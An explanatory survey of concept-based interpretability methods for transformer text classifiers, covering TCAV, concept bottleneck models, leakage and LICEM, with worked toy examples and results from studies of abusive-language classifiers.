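# Concept-based explanations for transformer text classifiers, with and without manually labelled concepts

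## What a concept explanation of a text classifier is

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative for film reviews, or World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech for news articles. Many classifiers are transformers, neural networks that turn a text into long lists of numbers and compute the class from those. The output is a class and its probability, which don't show why the text was assigned to that class. A concept-based explanation tries to show why in terms of ideas people already use, such as "rude service" or "sports statistics". It gives two numbers for each idea: how strongly the idea is present in the classifier's representation of the text, and how much it pushes the text towards each class.

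Class names are too coarse for this purpose, because quite different content can lead to the same class. In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) found one concept for technology corporations and another for cybersecurity and spam in a single news classifier.

### The classifier in two parts

Concept methods first split the classifier into two parts. The first part, h, takes a text x and returns a vector of numbers, called the embedding. The second part, g, takes the embedding and returns one raw score per class, called a logit. The classifier is therefore f(x) = g(h(x)). A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) splits the classifier at the penultimate layer, so g contains only the classification head. The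 split can also be made earlier, in which case g contains all the remaining layers.

A transformer breaks a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for every token at every layer, so we must choose which vector to use as the embedding of the text. BERT, a widely used transformer from 2018, puts a special marker, the CLS token, at the front of every text. *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced the model, uses the final vector at that position as the summary of the whole sequence. The CLS token can summarize the text that follows it because every BERT token draws on the tokens to its left and right. To adapt the model to a classification task, engineers add one new layer on top of the CLS vector and train it together with the rest of the model. In the smaller of the paper's two models, the vector has 768 numbers, so a new layer for classifying news into four topics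 needs only 4 × 768 = 3,072 weights, compared with the 110 million parameters already in the model.

Decoder models such as GPT and Llama work from left to right, and each token draws only on what came before it, so a marker at the front would carry no information about the text. Le Bail and colleagues therefore read the embedding at the last token before the label, the position from which the model predicts the class. In *ConSim*, Poché and colleagues did something similar with Llama-3-8B, which they prompted to name the class and did not fine-tune. The model's final operation scores every token in the vocabulary as the possible next one. Their g is this operation restricted to the tokens that name classes, and h is everything before it.

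An explanation built on one vector can cover only what that vector contains. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls the CLS token a suboptimal bottleneck, since other tokens and intermediate layers hold useful context that the CLS vector lacks. The missing context is not needed to explain g, which receives only the CLS vector. However, the explanation then relates the embedding to the class and does not explain how h produced the embedding from the words. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, instead read the vectors of all tokens at one layer of a BERT news classifier. They can locate a concept within an article, but they need an extra rule to decide whether the article as a whole shows it. They count an article as showing a concept if at least one of its tokens does.

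### Why not just highlight the words

The more familiar kind of explanation gives each word a score and highlights the high-scoring ones. Some methods compute the scores by deleting or masking words and measuring how the output changes. Others use the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as the input changes. A third approach takes the scores from the transformer's attention maps, which contain the weights that set how much each token draws on the others. *COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard et al., 2023) summarises the criticisms of these methods. Word scores can change a lot when the input changes a little, an adversary can manipulate them, and several research groups dispute that attention weights explain anything.

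Even reliable word scores would describe a text at too low a level. A restaurant review that reads "we waited forty minutes and nobody apologised" contains no word for rudeness, so highlighting "forty" and "nobody" leaves the reader to guess what the words mean together. Kerrigan and colleagues similarly argue that tokens may be too fine-grained for anyone to build a higher-level picture of the model from them. Word scores also apply to only one text at a time, while a concept can recur across thousands of texts and so describe how the classifier treats a whole class.

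*INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a software library for such explanations, describes a hypothetical case in which someone is debugging an emotion classifier. The highlighted words look sensible, yet some predictions are wrong. Concept explanations for each class then suggest that "fear" and "sadness" are poorly separated, and further checks reveal that the classes are numbered differently in different data sources. Such a fault is plausible, and someone looking at one text at a time could easily miss it because it affects whole classes.

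Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, rank types of explanation by how abstract they are, with word highlighting the least abstract. More abstract types are usually easier to understand but may reflect the model's behaviour less closely.

### Concepts as directions

The individual numbers in an embedding mostly do not stand for one idea each. Le Bail and colleagues review work showing that a single neuron (one coordinate of the vector) often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers had more success with directions, which are fixed combinations of coordinates. A concept direction is a vector in the embedding space that stands for one human idea, and the concept activation is the amount of that direction in a given text's embedding. This approach relies on the working hypothesis that networks store ideas as directions, which may not hold for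 every idea a person might care about.

A toy classifier with only two numbers in its embedding makes the arithmetic visible. Call the numbers h1 and h2, and let the head compute the score for "positive" as

score = 2·h1 − h2 − 1

where anything above zero counts as positive. Take two concept directions, a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. One review has activation 2 for a and activation 1 for b. Its embedding is

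2·(1, 0) + 1·(0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)

and its score is 2·2.6 − 0.8 − 1 = 3.4, so the toy classifier calls the review positive. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but the sums are the same.

"Activation" can be defined in different ways. In the toy example, activations are the coefficients that rebuild the embedding from the directions, and Jourdan and colleagues use the word this way. Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, instead take the dot product of the embedding with the direction and set small values to zero. For direction a in the toy example, the dot product is 2.6 and the coefficient is 2. The extra 0.6 comes from b, which points partly the same way as a. The dot product equals the coefficient when the directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, but directions that stand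 for related ideas will often point partly the same way.

### Where the concepts come from

Methods differ in when they introduce concepts and in whether they need concept labels, which are judgements about whether a given text shows a given concept. Post-hoc methods explain an already trained classifier without changing it, while built-in methods make concepts part of the classifier's design. Some methods need concept labels from the start. Others find directions in the embeddings without labels, and people then work out what each direction means.

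Methods exist for all four combinations of post-hoc or built-in and labelled or unlabelled. Concept activation vectors are post-hoc and labelled, because a researcher gathers texts that show a concept and learns a direction from them. A concept bottleneck model is built-in and labelled, because it first predicts the concepts and then computes the class from those predictions alone. Non-negative matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders, which break embeddings down into recurring directions, are post-hoc and unlabelled. Built-in, unlabelled methods are rarer. Jourdan and colleagues describe a network from 2019 that learned its own concepts during training and predicted the class from their presence or absence, and they consider its low accuracy a serious limitation.

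Madsen and colleagues compare the arguments for post-hoc and built-in explanations. A post-hoc method cannot lower the classifier's accuracy. It can also be applied after something has gone wrong, which matters in court, and it suits industries such as banking that already audit finished models. Critics reply that post-hoc explanations are often false, and that there is little reason to expect a model to be explainable if nobody designed it to be. Built-in methods seem more responsible for high-stakes decisions, but engineers have to design them for each task, and companies rarely do. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that a claim of inherent interpretability must be tested like any other. They cite attention, which researchers took to be inherently interpretable until experiments cast doubt on it.

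Concept-based methods require work either beforehand, to label concepts, or afterwards, to name the concepts they find. Poché and colleagues point out in *ConSim* that labelled concepts are hard to obtain and that building the datasets introduces considerable human bias. Unlabelled methods don't need these datasets, but they return a list of unnamed vectors.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

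Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. For a concept explanation, faithfulness means that the concepts it ranks as important are ones the classifier uses. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) studies the explanations that language models give for their own answers, but its definition of faithfulness also suits concept explanations of classifiers. Under that definition, a faithful explanation often cites concepts with large causal effects and seldom cites those with negligible ones.

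The toy classifier shows how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose a method returns the direction (1, 2), and the texts with the highest activations are all reviews that praise the acting. Most of them are positive, so "praise for the acting" looks like a good reason for a positive score. Adding one unit of this direction to the earlier review moves its embedding from (2.6, 0.8) to (3.6, 2.8), but the score, 2·3.6 − 2.8 − 1 = 3.4, does not change. The head's weights cancel along this direction, so adding any amount of it leaves the class the same, and the explanation is wrong about the classifier even though it fits the data.

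Zhao and colleagues compare this kind of error to blaming sunburn on ice cream, when hot weather increases both sunburn and ice cream sales. They also found something close to it in real classifiers. In one experiment, they took a small transformer trained on film reviews and extracted concepts by principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the embeddings vary most. When they rebuilt the embeddings from those concepts, 85.18% of the predictions stayed the same, but removing a single concept shifted that figure by only 0.01 percentage points on average. Some of the directions may still be useful, since several might carry the same information, making up for the loss of any one. But anyone who took a single direction as the reason for a prediction, and expected the prediction to change without it, would nearly always be wrong.

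The same caution applies to the "sports statistics" concept that Kerrigan and colleagues found in their news classifier. Articles that activate it mostly belong to Sports, and the classifier gives Sports a high probability at every level of activation. This association makes the concept a good candidate, but only changing the embedding can show whether the classifier depends on it.

Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation shows how the model reasoned. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, that may be the worst case of all. They also warn against testing faithfulness by asking whether explanations help people. Suppose a system highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn to trust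 the explanations that look better and would make better decisions, even though the highlights are meaningless.

Nobody can observe the classifier's "reasoning" directly and check an explanation against it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that researchers instead rely on indirect measures, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models, and that validation remains an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg think it more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input than to ask whether it is faithful, because any explanation simplifies and someone can always find an input where it fails.

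A third property is stability, which means that repeating the method with another random sample of texts or another random seed gives the same explanation. The INTERPRETO library measures stability separately from faithfulness, which makes sense because a method can have either without the other. A method that returned (1, 2) on every run would be stable but wrong about the toy classifier. A method can also be faithful but unstable. For example, one run might return a and b while the next returns the plain axes (1, 0) and (0, 1), with activations 2.6 and 0.8. Both runs rebuild the review's embedding exactly and give a score of 3.4, so neither is wrong, but a reader who saw both would get two different explanations of the same decision.

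### The order of work

For post-hoc methods without concept labels, Poché and colleagues, in *INTERPRETO*, lay out four steps:

1. Collect embeddings: split the classifier into h and g, and run a set of texts through h.
2. Find directions in those embeddings, which also gives each text its concept activations.
3. Name the directions, usually by looking at the texts or words that activate them most.
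4. Measure how important each direction is to each class.

With labelled concepts, naming comes first, because someone has to decide what "rude service" means before collecting examples of it. The order of the last two steps is also debatable. Jourdan and colleagues rank the directions by importance before interpreting them. They worry about confirmation bias, because the concepts people find relevant are often not the ones the model uses, and someone who has already read a sensible-looking concept may be inclined to believe the model uses it.

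## Testing a concept from labelled examples

A user who suspects that a sentiment classifier penalises "rude service" can already name the concept, but needs to find a direction in the classifier's activations that represents it. The standard method is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced for image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. In their running example, they measure how much stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras. The user defines the concept with a set of examples after training, so the network's developers need not have thought about stripes.

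### The procedure

For a text classifier f(x) = g(h(x)), TCAV works as follows:

1. Gather texts that show the concept, and a set of random texts.
2. Run both sets through h and keep their embeddings at the chosen layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of embeddings apart. The concept activation vector (CAV), v, is the vector at right angles to its decision boundary, pointing towards the concept texts.
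4. For each text x of class k, compute the sensitivity S(x) = ∇g_k(h(x)) · v, where g_k is the logit of class k.
5. Report the TCAV score, which is the share of the class's texts with S(x) > 0.

The gradient in step 4 lists how fast the logit changes as each coordinate of the embedding grows. Its dot product with v is therefore the rate at which the logit changes when the embedding moves a tiny distance along v:

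S(x) = limit, as ε goes to 0, of [g_k(h(x) + εv) − g_k(h(x))] / ε

A score near 1 means that moving towards the concept raises the logit for almost every text in the class, and a score near 0 means that it does so for almost none. A score near 0.5 suggests no consistent effect.

Any set of texts, even a meaningless one, will produce a CAV. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat steps 1 to 5, typically 500 times, with a fresh random set each time. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, with a stricter threshold to allow for multiple tests. In their zebra experiment, "dotted" got a high score at one layer but failed this test.

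In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) ran TCAV on three abusive-language classifiers, using random tweets as the "concepts". The scores averaged between 0.5 and 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.4. TCAV scores range from 0 to 1, so a spread that wide means many runs scored near one end or the other. A single high score is therefore very weak evidence that a classifier is sensitive to a concept.

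### Fitting the vector and choosing the layer

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, describe three common ways to compute a CAV. The original code defaults to a linear support vector machine (SVM) trained with hinge loss, which penalises only embeddings that are on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. Logistic regression takes every embedding into account, though the ones near the boundary still count most. The third way needs no training at all:

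v = (mean embedding of the concept texts) − (mean embedding of the random texts)

If the toy classifier's concept texts average (2.6, 1.8) and the random texts average (2, 1), then the difference is v = (0.6, 0.8), which is direction b. Wenkmann and Garreau cite a measured speed-up of about 46 times for this difference of means and find that the three methods produce similar vectors.

The difference of means also tends to be steadier. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) explains that an SVM's boundary depends on the few examples nearest to it, while a mean uses every example. *ConEx* (2026), a recent method for images, builds its CAVs from means for the same reason. But a steadier direction is not necessarily a better one. On ImageNet, a large image collection, Aslam and colleagues mostly got more consistent scores across layers with the SVM, and they suspect that the difference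 of means found a worse direction there.

In *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022) first trained a linear classifier, but its results depended so much on the choice of random texts that they could not reproduce them. They switched to a plain average of the concept embeddings, which needs no random texts. A plain average also contains whatever all texts have in common, so random tweets give roughly the same direction every time. In their experiments that direction scored 0, so they compare each concept with 0 instead of 0.5. The shared part probably also makes the test stricter, because a concept has to outweigh it before its score can rise.

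The choice of layer depends on the concept. Kim and colleagues measured how accurately the linear classifier separated held-out examples at each layer of an image network. Colours were easy to separate at every layer, while objects became easier in the later layers. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that researchers usually pick a deeper layer but that some concepts show up better in shallower ones. For text, Wenkmann and Garreau used layers 2 and 4 of a BERT sentiment classifier. Nejadgholi and colleagues used the final CLS vector of RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, so g contains only the classification head.

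### When only a linear head follows

The late layers are where the TCAV score loses most of its information. The toy classifier computes 2·h1 − h2 − 1, so its gradient is (2, −1) for every text. The sensitivity to direction b = (0.6, 0.8) is

2·0.6 − 0.8 = 0.4

for every text, and b gets a TCAV score of 1. Direction a = (1, 0) has a sensitivity of 2 and also gets a score of 1. Yet a matters five times as much per unit. To bring the earlier review's score down from 3.4 to zero, we would have to subtract 1.7 units of a or 8.5 units of b.

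Aslam and colleagues prove the general version. If the rest of the classifier is a linear function of the embedding z, g_k(z) = w·z + c, then its gradient is w for every text. The sensitivity is therefore always w·v, and the TCAV score is 1 if w·v is positive and 0 otherwise, so it gives the sign of the effect but not its size.

Repeated runs don't solve this problem. If the CAV is close to b every time, all 500 runs return 1, and b passes the significance test as convincingly as a. A score of 0 is just as uninformative. Moving along direction (1, 2) doesn't change the toy classifier's output, so the direction has a sensitivity of exactly zero and scores 0, the same as a direction that strongly opposes the class. A slight error in estimating it, say (1.01, 2), would change the score to 1. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) propose *α-TCAV*, which replaces this jump from 0 to 1 with a smooth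 curve.

A classifier with a non-linear head, such as RoBERTa's default head, can produce TCAV scores between 0 and 1, but in practice the scores may still be almost all 0 or 1. Aslam and colleagues took a RoBERTa classifier of toxic Wikipedia comments and compared TCAV scores at a point inside the head, after the last non-linearity, with scores at five earlier layers. They measured agreement as 1 minus the average difference between the scores. With difference-of-means CAVs, the agreement was 1.000 at all five layers. Since the score inside the head can only be 0 or 1 on any run, the scores at the earlier layers must also have been almost all 0 or 1. Aslam and colleagues treat the agreement as a way to save computation, because a single dot product can replace thousands of gradients. However, such scores are little use for ranking concepts by importance, because many concepts will have the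 same score.

The obvious remedy is to use the magnitude of the sensitivities, which Kim and colleagues mention as an option. Nejadgholi and colleagues did this in the 2023 study by adding up the positive sensitivities and dividing by the number of texts. In the toy classifier this gives 2 for a and 0.4 for b. The result depends on the scale of the logits, which can differ between classifiers, so it is most informative when compared with the value for random concepts in the same classifier.

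### What counts as an example in text

A sentence about rude service also has a topic, a length and a style, whereas a photograph of a striped cloth shows little besides stripes. The linear classifier in step 3 will use whatever difference separates the two sets most easily.

The simplest examples are single words. For BERT on IMDB film reviews, Wenkmann and Garreau defined their concepts with hand-picked positive, negative and neutral adjectives. They extended *TCAV NLP*, a tutorial from the software library Captum, which explains a small convolutional network trained on the same reviews. Each of the tutorial's examples of a positive adjective is seven tokens long, with a word such as "good" or "fantastic" surrounded by full stops and sometimes padding. These words also include "grotesque", which is usually negative. The random examples are snippets of poetry, and those printed in the tutorial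 contain no full stops. A linear classifier could separate such sets by the full stops without learning anything about sentiment.

*Towards Procedural Fairness* (Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues, 2022) builds five concepts, one for each level of sentiment from very negative to very positive, by filling the template "They are ___" with 100 adjectives per level. All five share the template, so the neutral concept works as a control. It scored 0 for every class, which shows that the classifier was not reacting to the template.

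Other studies use whole texts as examples, which are closer to what the classifier processes in use. For the 2022 study of implicit abuse, Nejadgholi and colleagues chose 100 tweets per concept by hand. Aslam and colleagues took Wikipedia comments that annotators had marked as insulting or obscene and compared them with random tweets. Because these two sets came from different websites, the CAV may partly encode whether a text is a Wikipedia comment.

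The toy classifier shows how much such a mismatch can distort the TCAV score. Suppose praise for the acting moves an embedding by (1, 2), which the classifier ignores. Reviewers who praise the acting also tend to like the film, which adds half a unit of a. The difference of means is then (1.5, 2), and the sensitivity is 2·1.5 − 2 = 1. The TCAV score is 1, entirely because of the extra half unit. Comparing with equally enthusiastic reviews that don't mention the acting would cancel that half unit. Kim and colleagues do something similar with relative CAVs, which separate a concept from related concepts, such as stripes from dots and meshes, instead of from random examples.

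Studies usually use between 30 and a few hundred labelled examples. Kim and colleagues got sensible results with 30 pictures per concept, and Wenkmann and Garreau put the average in Broden, a widely used set of labelled images, at about 50. The text studies mostly use 100 or more. Random texts take almost no effort to collect, so researchers can use many more of them. In the 2023 study, each CAV came from 50 concept examples and 200 random tweets.

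### What TCAV found in abuse classifiers

Most of the work on text concerns abusive language, where the concepts are easy to name and mistakes hurt people. In their 2022 study of implicit abuse, Nejadgholi and colleagues tested whether classifiers trained before the COVID-19 pandemic would recognise the anti-Asian abuse that came with it. They collected explicit examples, which contain insults or profanity, and implicit ones such as "it is not covid 19 but wuhanvirus". A classifier trained on Wikipedia comments scored 0.96 for the explicit concept, and one trained on older tweets scored 0.92. For implicit abuse, both scored 0.00 with examples from one dataset. With examples from another, they scored 0.32 and 0.19, which did not differ significantly from random. A classifier trained on pandemic tweets about East Asia scored 0.87 and 0.70 with the same two sets of implicit examples.

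These scores matched the classifiers' performance. The Wikipedia classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.69 on a dataset of mostly explicit abuse but only 0.27 on one of mostly implicit abuse. The researchers then used TCAV to choose new training data. They mixed each candidate text with a few explicit examples and measured how far the TCAV score dropped, since a larger drop suggests a less explicit text. Adding the 3,000 least explicit texts raised the F1 score on the implicit dataset to 0.61. Adding 4,000 texts chosen for the classifier's low confidence, a more conventional method, raised it to 0.54, and adding the whole training set of 16,000 raised it to 0.58. Because acting on the explanation improved the classifier, this result is better evidence for the explanation than a plausible score would be.

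In the template study, Nejadgholi and colleagues examined a classifier trained on about 1.8 million news-site comments, whose developers had already tried to reduce its bias against identity groups. With "They are ___", very negative adjectives scored 0.87 for the class "toxicity" and 0.92 for "insult", while neutral and positive ones scored 0, as they should. The researchers then replaced "They" with the names of groups, which revealed a fault that testing sentiment alone could not have shown. For gay people, Black people and Muslims, the scores stayed high even with positive adjectives, so a sentence like "Black people are wonderful" pushes a text towards "toxic". For disabled people, the classifier made the opposite mistake and did not react even to very negative adjectives. These results come from one sentence pattern, and the researchers leave other phrasings to future work.

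The 2023 study compared three classifiers on sentences of the form "They are ___", where the blank was filled with a word for one of four negative emotions. Each cell gives the TCAV score, then the magnitude.

| Classifier | Disgust | Anger | Sadness | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 0.48 / 0.05 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.02 | 0.19 / 0.01 |
| Jigsaw | 0.98 / 0.08 | 0.93 / 0.05 | 0.91 / 0.03 | 0.95 / 0.05 |
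| TweetEval | 1 / 0.20 | 1 / 0.17 | 1 / 0.11 | 1 / 0.13 |

TCAV scores do not distinguish the four emotions in the TweetEval classifier, and they barely do in the Jigsaw classifier. The magnitudes differ between the two classifiers, and in TweetEval the magnitude for disgust is nearly twice that for sadness. Nejadgholi and colleagues concluded that the TweetEval classifier relies so heavily on negative emotion that it gives too little weight to context.

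They checked this with abusive and harmless sentences built around the same kinds of emotion words, and measured how badly each classifier confused the two across all decision thresholds. For disgust, TweetEval was the worst, with an error measure of 0.36 against 0.08 for Jigsaw and 0.13 for Civil Comments. But for anger, Civil Comments did almost as badly as TweetEval (0.35 against 0.36), although its magnitude was only 0.02. They consider the two methods to be in agreement, which seems fair for TweetEval overall but too generous for anger.

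### Encoded or used

Schnoor and colleagues separate two questions that a CAV can help answer. The first is whether the classifier encodes the concept, and the evidence is how accurately the linear classifier in step 3 separates held-out examples. The second is whether the classifier uses the concept for its prediction, and the evidence is the sensitivity. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) makes the same distinction. An older technique, the probing classifier, provides evidence only on the first question.

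The answers can differ, as they do for direction (1, 2) in the toy classifier. Something similar probably happened in the pandemic study. The classifier trained on pandemic tweets scored 0 for a concept made of tweets that mention COVID-19 without hatred. Its training data was full of the topic, but the topic was no reason to call a tweet abusive. The two older classifiers also scored 0, and their training data predated the pandemic. The score is the same in both cases, though the accuracy of a linear classifier might distinguish them.

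Kim and colleagues tested whether TCAV scores reflect how much a model uses a concept, in a setting where they could check this independently. They trained image classifiers on pictures with the class name written at the bottom, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the classifiers on pictures without captions to see which had relied on the image and which on the caption. The TCAV scores closely matched the results.

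A low TCAV score can also come from incoherent examples. In the template study, Nejadgholi and colleagues mixed very negative and very positive adjectives into one concept. Adding sentences with these adjectives to random tweets raised the predicted probability of toxicity by 0.11 on average, about as much as sentences with moderately negative adjectives did (0.12). Yet the mixed concept scored only 0.01, compared with 0.47 for the moderately negative adjectives. Its CAV averaged words with opposite meanings and no longer pointed towards either. Anyone who gets a low score should therefore check whether the examples belong together before concluding that the classifier ignores the concept.

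## Building a classifier on labelled concepts

TCAV lets a user test whether an existing classifier responds to a concept, but the classifier's decisions can still depend on other things. Engineers who can build a new classifier can instead make every decision depend only on a fixed list of concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) did this in *Concept Bottleneck Models* by resizing one layer of a neural network to have one unit per concept and training each unit to match human labels for its concept. They tried the method on knee X-rays and bird photographs, and other researchers later adapted it to text.

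### The concept layer and the last step

In a text classifier, h stays as it was, but g now has two steps. A concept layer turns the embedding into m concept scores, ĉ1 to ĉm, each between 0 and 1 and meant as the probability that the text shows the concept. A linear layer then computes the logit of each class k from these scores alone:

logit_k = w_k1·ĉ1 + w_k2·ĉ2 + … + w_km·ĉm + b_k

The weight w_kj gives the effect of concept j on class k for all texts, and the product w_kj·ĉj gives the concept's contribution for one text. Concept importance is therefore already in the formula and doesn't have to be estimated from gradients. This requires the last step to be linear. For the X-rays, Koh and colleagues instead used a small three-layer network, which has no single weight for each concept.

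Take a restaurant-review classifier with two concepts, good food and rude service, and let the logit for "positive" be

2·food − 3·rude + 0.5

A review with scores of 0.9 for good food and 0.8 for rude service has a logit of 1.8 − 2.4 + 0.5 = −0.1. The classifier labels it negative, and the explanation is that rude service outweighed good food. A reader who sees that the waiter was joking can set the rude-service score to 0, which raises the logit to 2.3 and changes the prediction to positive.

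Koh and colleagues call such a correction an intervention. It changes the concept's value inside the model and does not show cause and effect in the world. It makes sense only if the concept layer is accurate, since otherwise the number the reader changes may not represent "rude service". For text, *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) reports that four interventions raised accuracy from 90.6% to 91.8% on a news classifier and from 92.7% to 94.0% on a film-genre classifier. More than half of each gain came from the first intervention.

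### Two losses and a label for every text

Each training example contains a text, its class, and a yes-or-no label for every concept. The concept loss measures how far the concept scores are from these labels, and the task loss measures how far the predicted class is from the true one. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of combining the two losses.

- **Independent:** the concept layer learns from the concept labels, and the last step learns to predict the class from the true labels. The two meet only when the model is in use.
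- **Sequential:** the concept layer learns first, and the last step then learns from its predicted scores.
- **Joint:** both learn together by minimising task loss + λ·concept loss.

In joint training, λ sets how much weight the concepts get. As λ approaches 0, the model becomes an ordinary classifier whose concept units need not match the labelled concepts. On the bird photographs, an ordinary classifier misidentified the species 17.5% of the time, the joint model 19.9%, and the other two models about 24%. The joint model did better than those two because it could adjust its concepts to suit the task, but this also makes it less trustworthy.

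All three need a label for every concept on every training text. With 20 concepts and 10,000 texts, that is 200,000 judgements, and an annotator may have to read a whole text to make one of them. For the same 20 concepts, TCAV needs 2,000 examples if each concept has 100. Adding a concept later means labelling all 10,000 texts for it and retraining, whereas a TCAV user only has to collect one more set of examples. Koh and colleagues had bird photographs with 112 labelled attributes, but the labels were noisy, so they gave every bird of a species the attributes that most photographs of that species showed. That would rarely work for text, because texts in the same class don't share concepts as consistently as birds of the same species share attributes. Many negative reviews, for example, don't mention the service.

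### Leakage

The last step of a concept bottleneck model receives only concept scores, but a score between 0 and 1 can carry more information than whether the concept is present. This extra information is called leakage, and because of it the model may not be as faithful as its structure suggests.

Suppose a classifier has one concept, "mentions the service", and every review in the data mentions it. The true concept is useless for predicting the class. Joint training could still produce a concept layer whose output ĉ is 0.95 for positive reviews and 0.55 for negative ones. Both are above 0.5, so the concept accuracy is perfect. If the last step computes 10·ĉ − 7.5, positive reviews get +2 and negative ones −2, and the classifier labels every review correctly. Its explanation would attribute the positive predictions to mentioning the service, even though the negative reviews mention it too.

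If someone intervenes by setting the concept to its true value, 1, the logit becomes 2.5 for every review, and the model classifies all the negative ones as positive. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that correcting concepts can lower the accuracy of leaking models for this reason. It defines leakage as the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy possible from the true concepts. If half of the reviews are positive, the true concept allows at most 50% accuracy, so the leakage here is 50 percentage points.

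Leakage can also be measured in terms of information. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as the case where

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here I is mutual information, Ĉ is the predicted concept, C is the true concept and Y is the class. Mutual information measures how much information one variable contains about another. In the example, the left side is one bit and the right side is zero. Predicted concepts can also carry too much information about each other, which is called inter-concept leakage.

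Leakage occurs in practice. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) compares models that each had a single concept with an "oracle" that predicted the class from the true value of the same concept. The independent and sequential models did about as well as the oracle, but the joint model did better, so its concept score must have contained other information about the class.

When a model leaks, its weights still show exactly how it computes the class from its concept scores. But those scores don't measure only the concepts they are named after, so an explanation that uses the names can mislead readers. Even without leakage, the weights explain only how the model gets from concept scores to a class, not how it decided that the service was rude.

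One remedy is to round the concept scores to 0 or 1, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls a hard concept bottleneck. In the example, both kinds of review would then get a 1, so the last step could not distinguish them. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes a softer version, which treats the score as a probability, randomly draws 0s and 1s from it and averages the resulting predictions. This probably leaves some leakage, because the average still depends on the score. Independent training also helps, because the last step is never trained on predicted scores and so cannot learn to exploit them.

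A model can have a low leakage score and still be unfaithful. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark for image models, includes a model whose leakage is almost zero because it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts.

### Replacing the annotators with a language model

The cost of labels was the first obstacle for text, but a language model can supply both the concepts and the labels. Bhan and colleagues describe three such methods. The Text Bottleneck Model (TBM, 2023) has GPT-4 propose concepts from texts that a simple classifier gets wrong. TBM can't run without GPT-4, which also assesses the concepts in every new text. C3M (2024) adds concepts from ChatGPT to a human-labelled set and trains its own concept layer on the labels. CB-LLM (2024) gets candidate concepts from ChatGPT but doesn't query it about every text. Its labels are scores from a sentence-embedding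 model that measure how close each text is to each concept.

Bhan and colleagues reran C3M and CB-LLM on top of BERT, using a smaller language model, Gemma-2-9B, as C3M's annotator. On AG News, which has four classes of news articles, both came within a point of the unrestricted classifier's 91.0%, but their concept layers were much less accurate. On film genres, CB-LLM predicted the class correctly 91.4% of the time, but its F1 score for detecting concepts was only 29.8 out of 100. Part of the gap may come from the test, which converted CB-LLM's numerical scores to yes or no. But with class predictions this accurate and concept detection this poor, the concept scores probably contain information other than the concepts, which the model uses to predict the class.

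### LICEM

A fixed weight per concept is also a crude way to read a text. De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Linearly-interpretable concept embedding models for text analysis*, give the example of a drug review that reports side effects but adds that most other medications cause them too. A bottleneck model with a large negative weight on "side effects" calls the review negative. Their model, LICEM, chooses new weights for each text:

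logit_k(x) = Σ_j w_kj(x)·ĉj(x) + b_k(x)

LICEM represents every concept by a vector as well as a score. A small network takes the vector for "side effects" and outputs that concept's weights for this text, which can be close to zero. The training loss penalises large weights to keep the number of concepts in each equation small. It also penalises large values of b_k so that the classifier doesn't bypass the concepts.

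The supervised form needs concept labels. In Self-LICEM, the language model that produces the embedding also answers yes or no to whether each concept is present. These answers are used directly as the concept scores, so training uses only the task loss. *Self-supervised Interpretable Concept-based Models for Text Classification* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the group, reports accuracies on drug reviews of 63.3% for the supervised form and 66.5% for the self-supervised form. An unrestricted classifier reached 63.7%, and a plain bottleneck with a linear last step reached 34.6%. The self-supervised form may have done better than the supervised one because the language model's answers contain information that its embedding lacks.

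The leakage problem returns through the flexible weights. A LICEM could predict "good food" for every review and give it a weight of +1 in positive reviews and −1 in negative ones. The class would then come from the weights, and the reader could not check why they differ. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* makes a related criticism of concept embedding models, the family LICEM builds on, whose richer representations tend to leak more.

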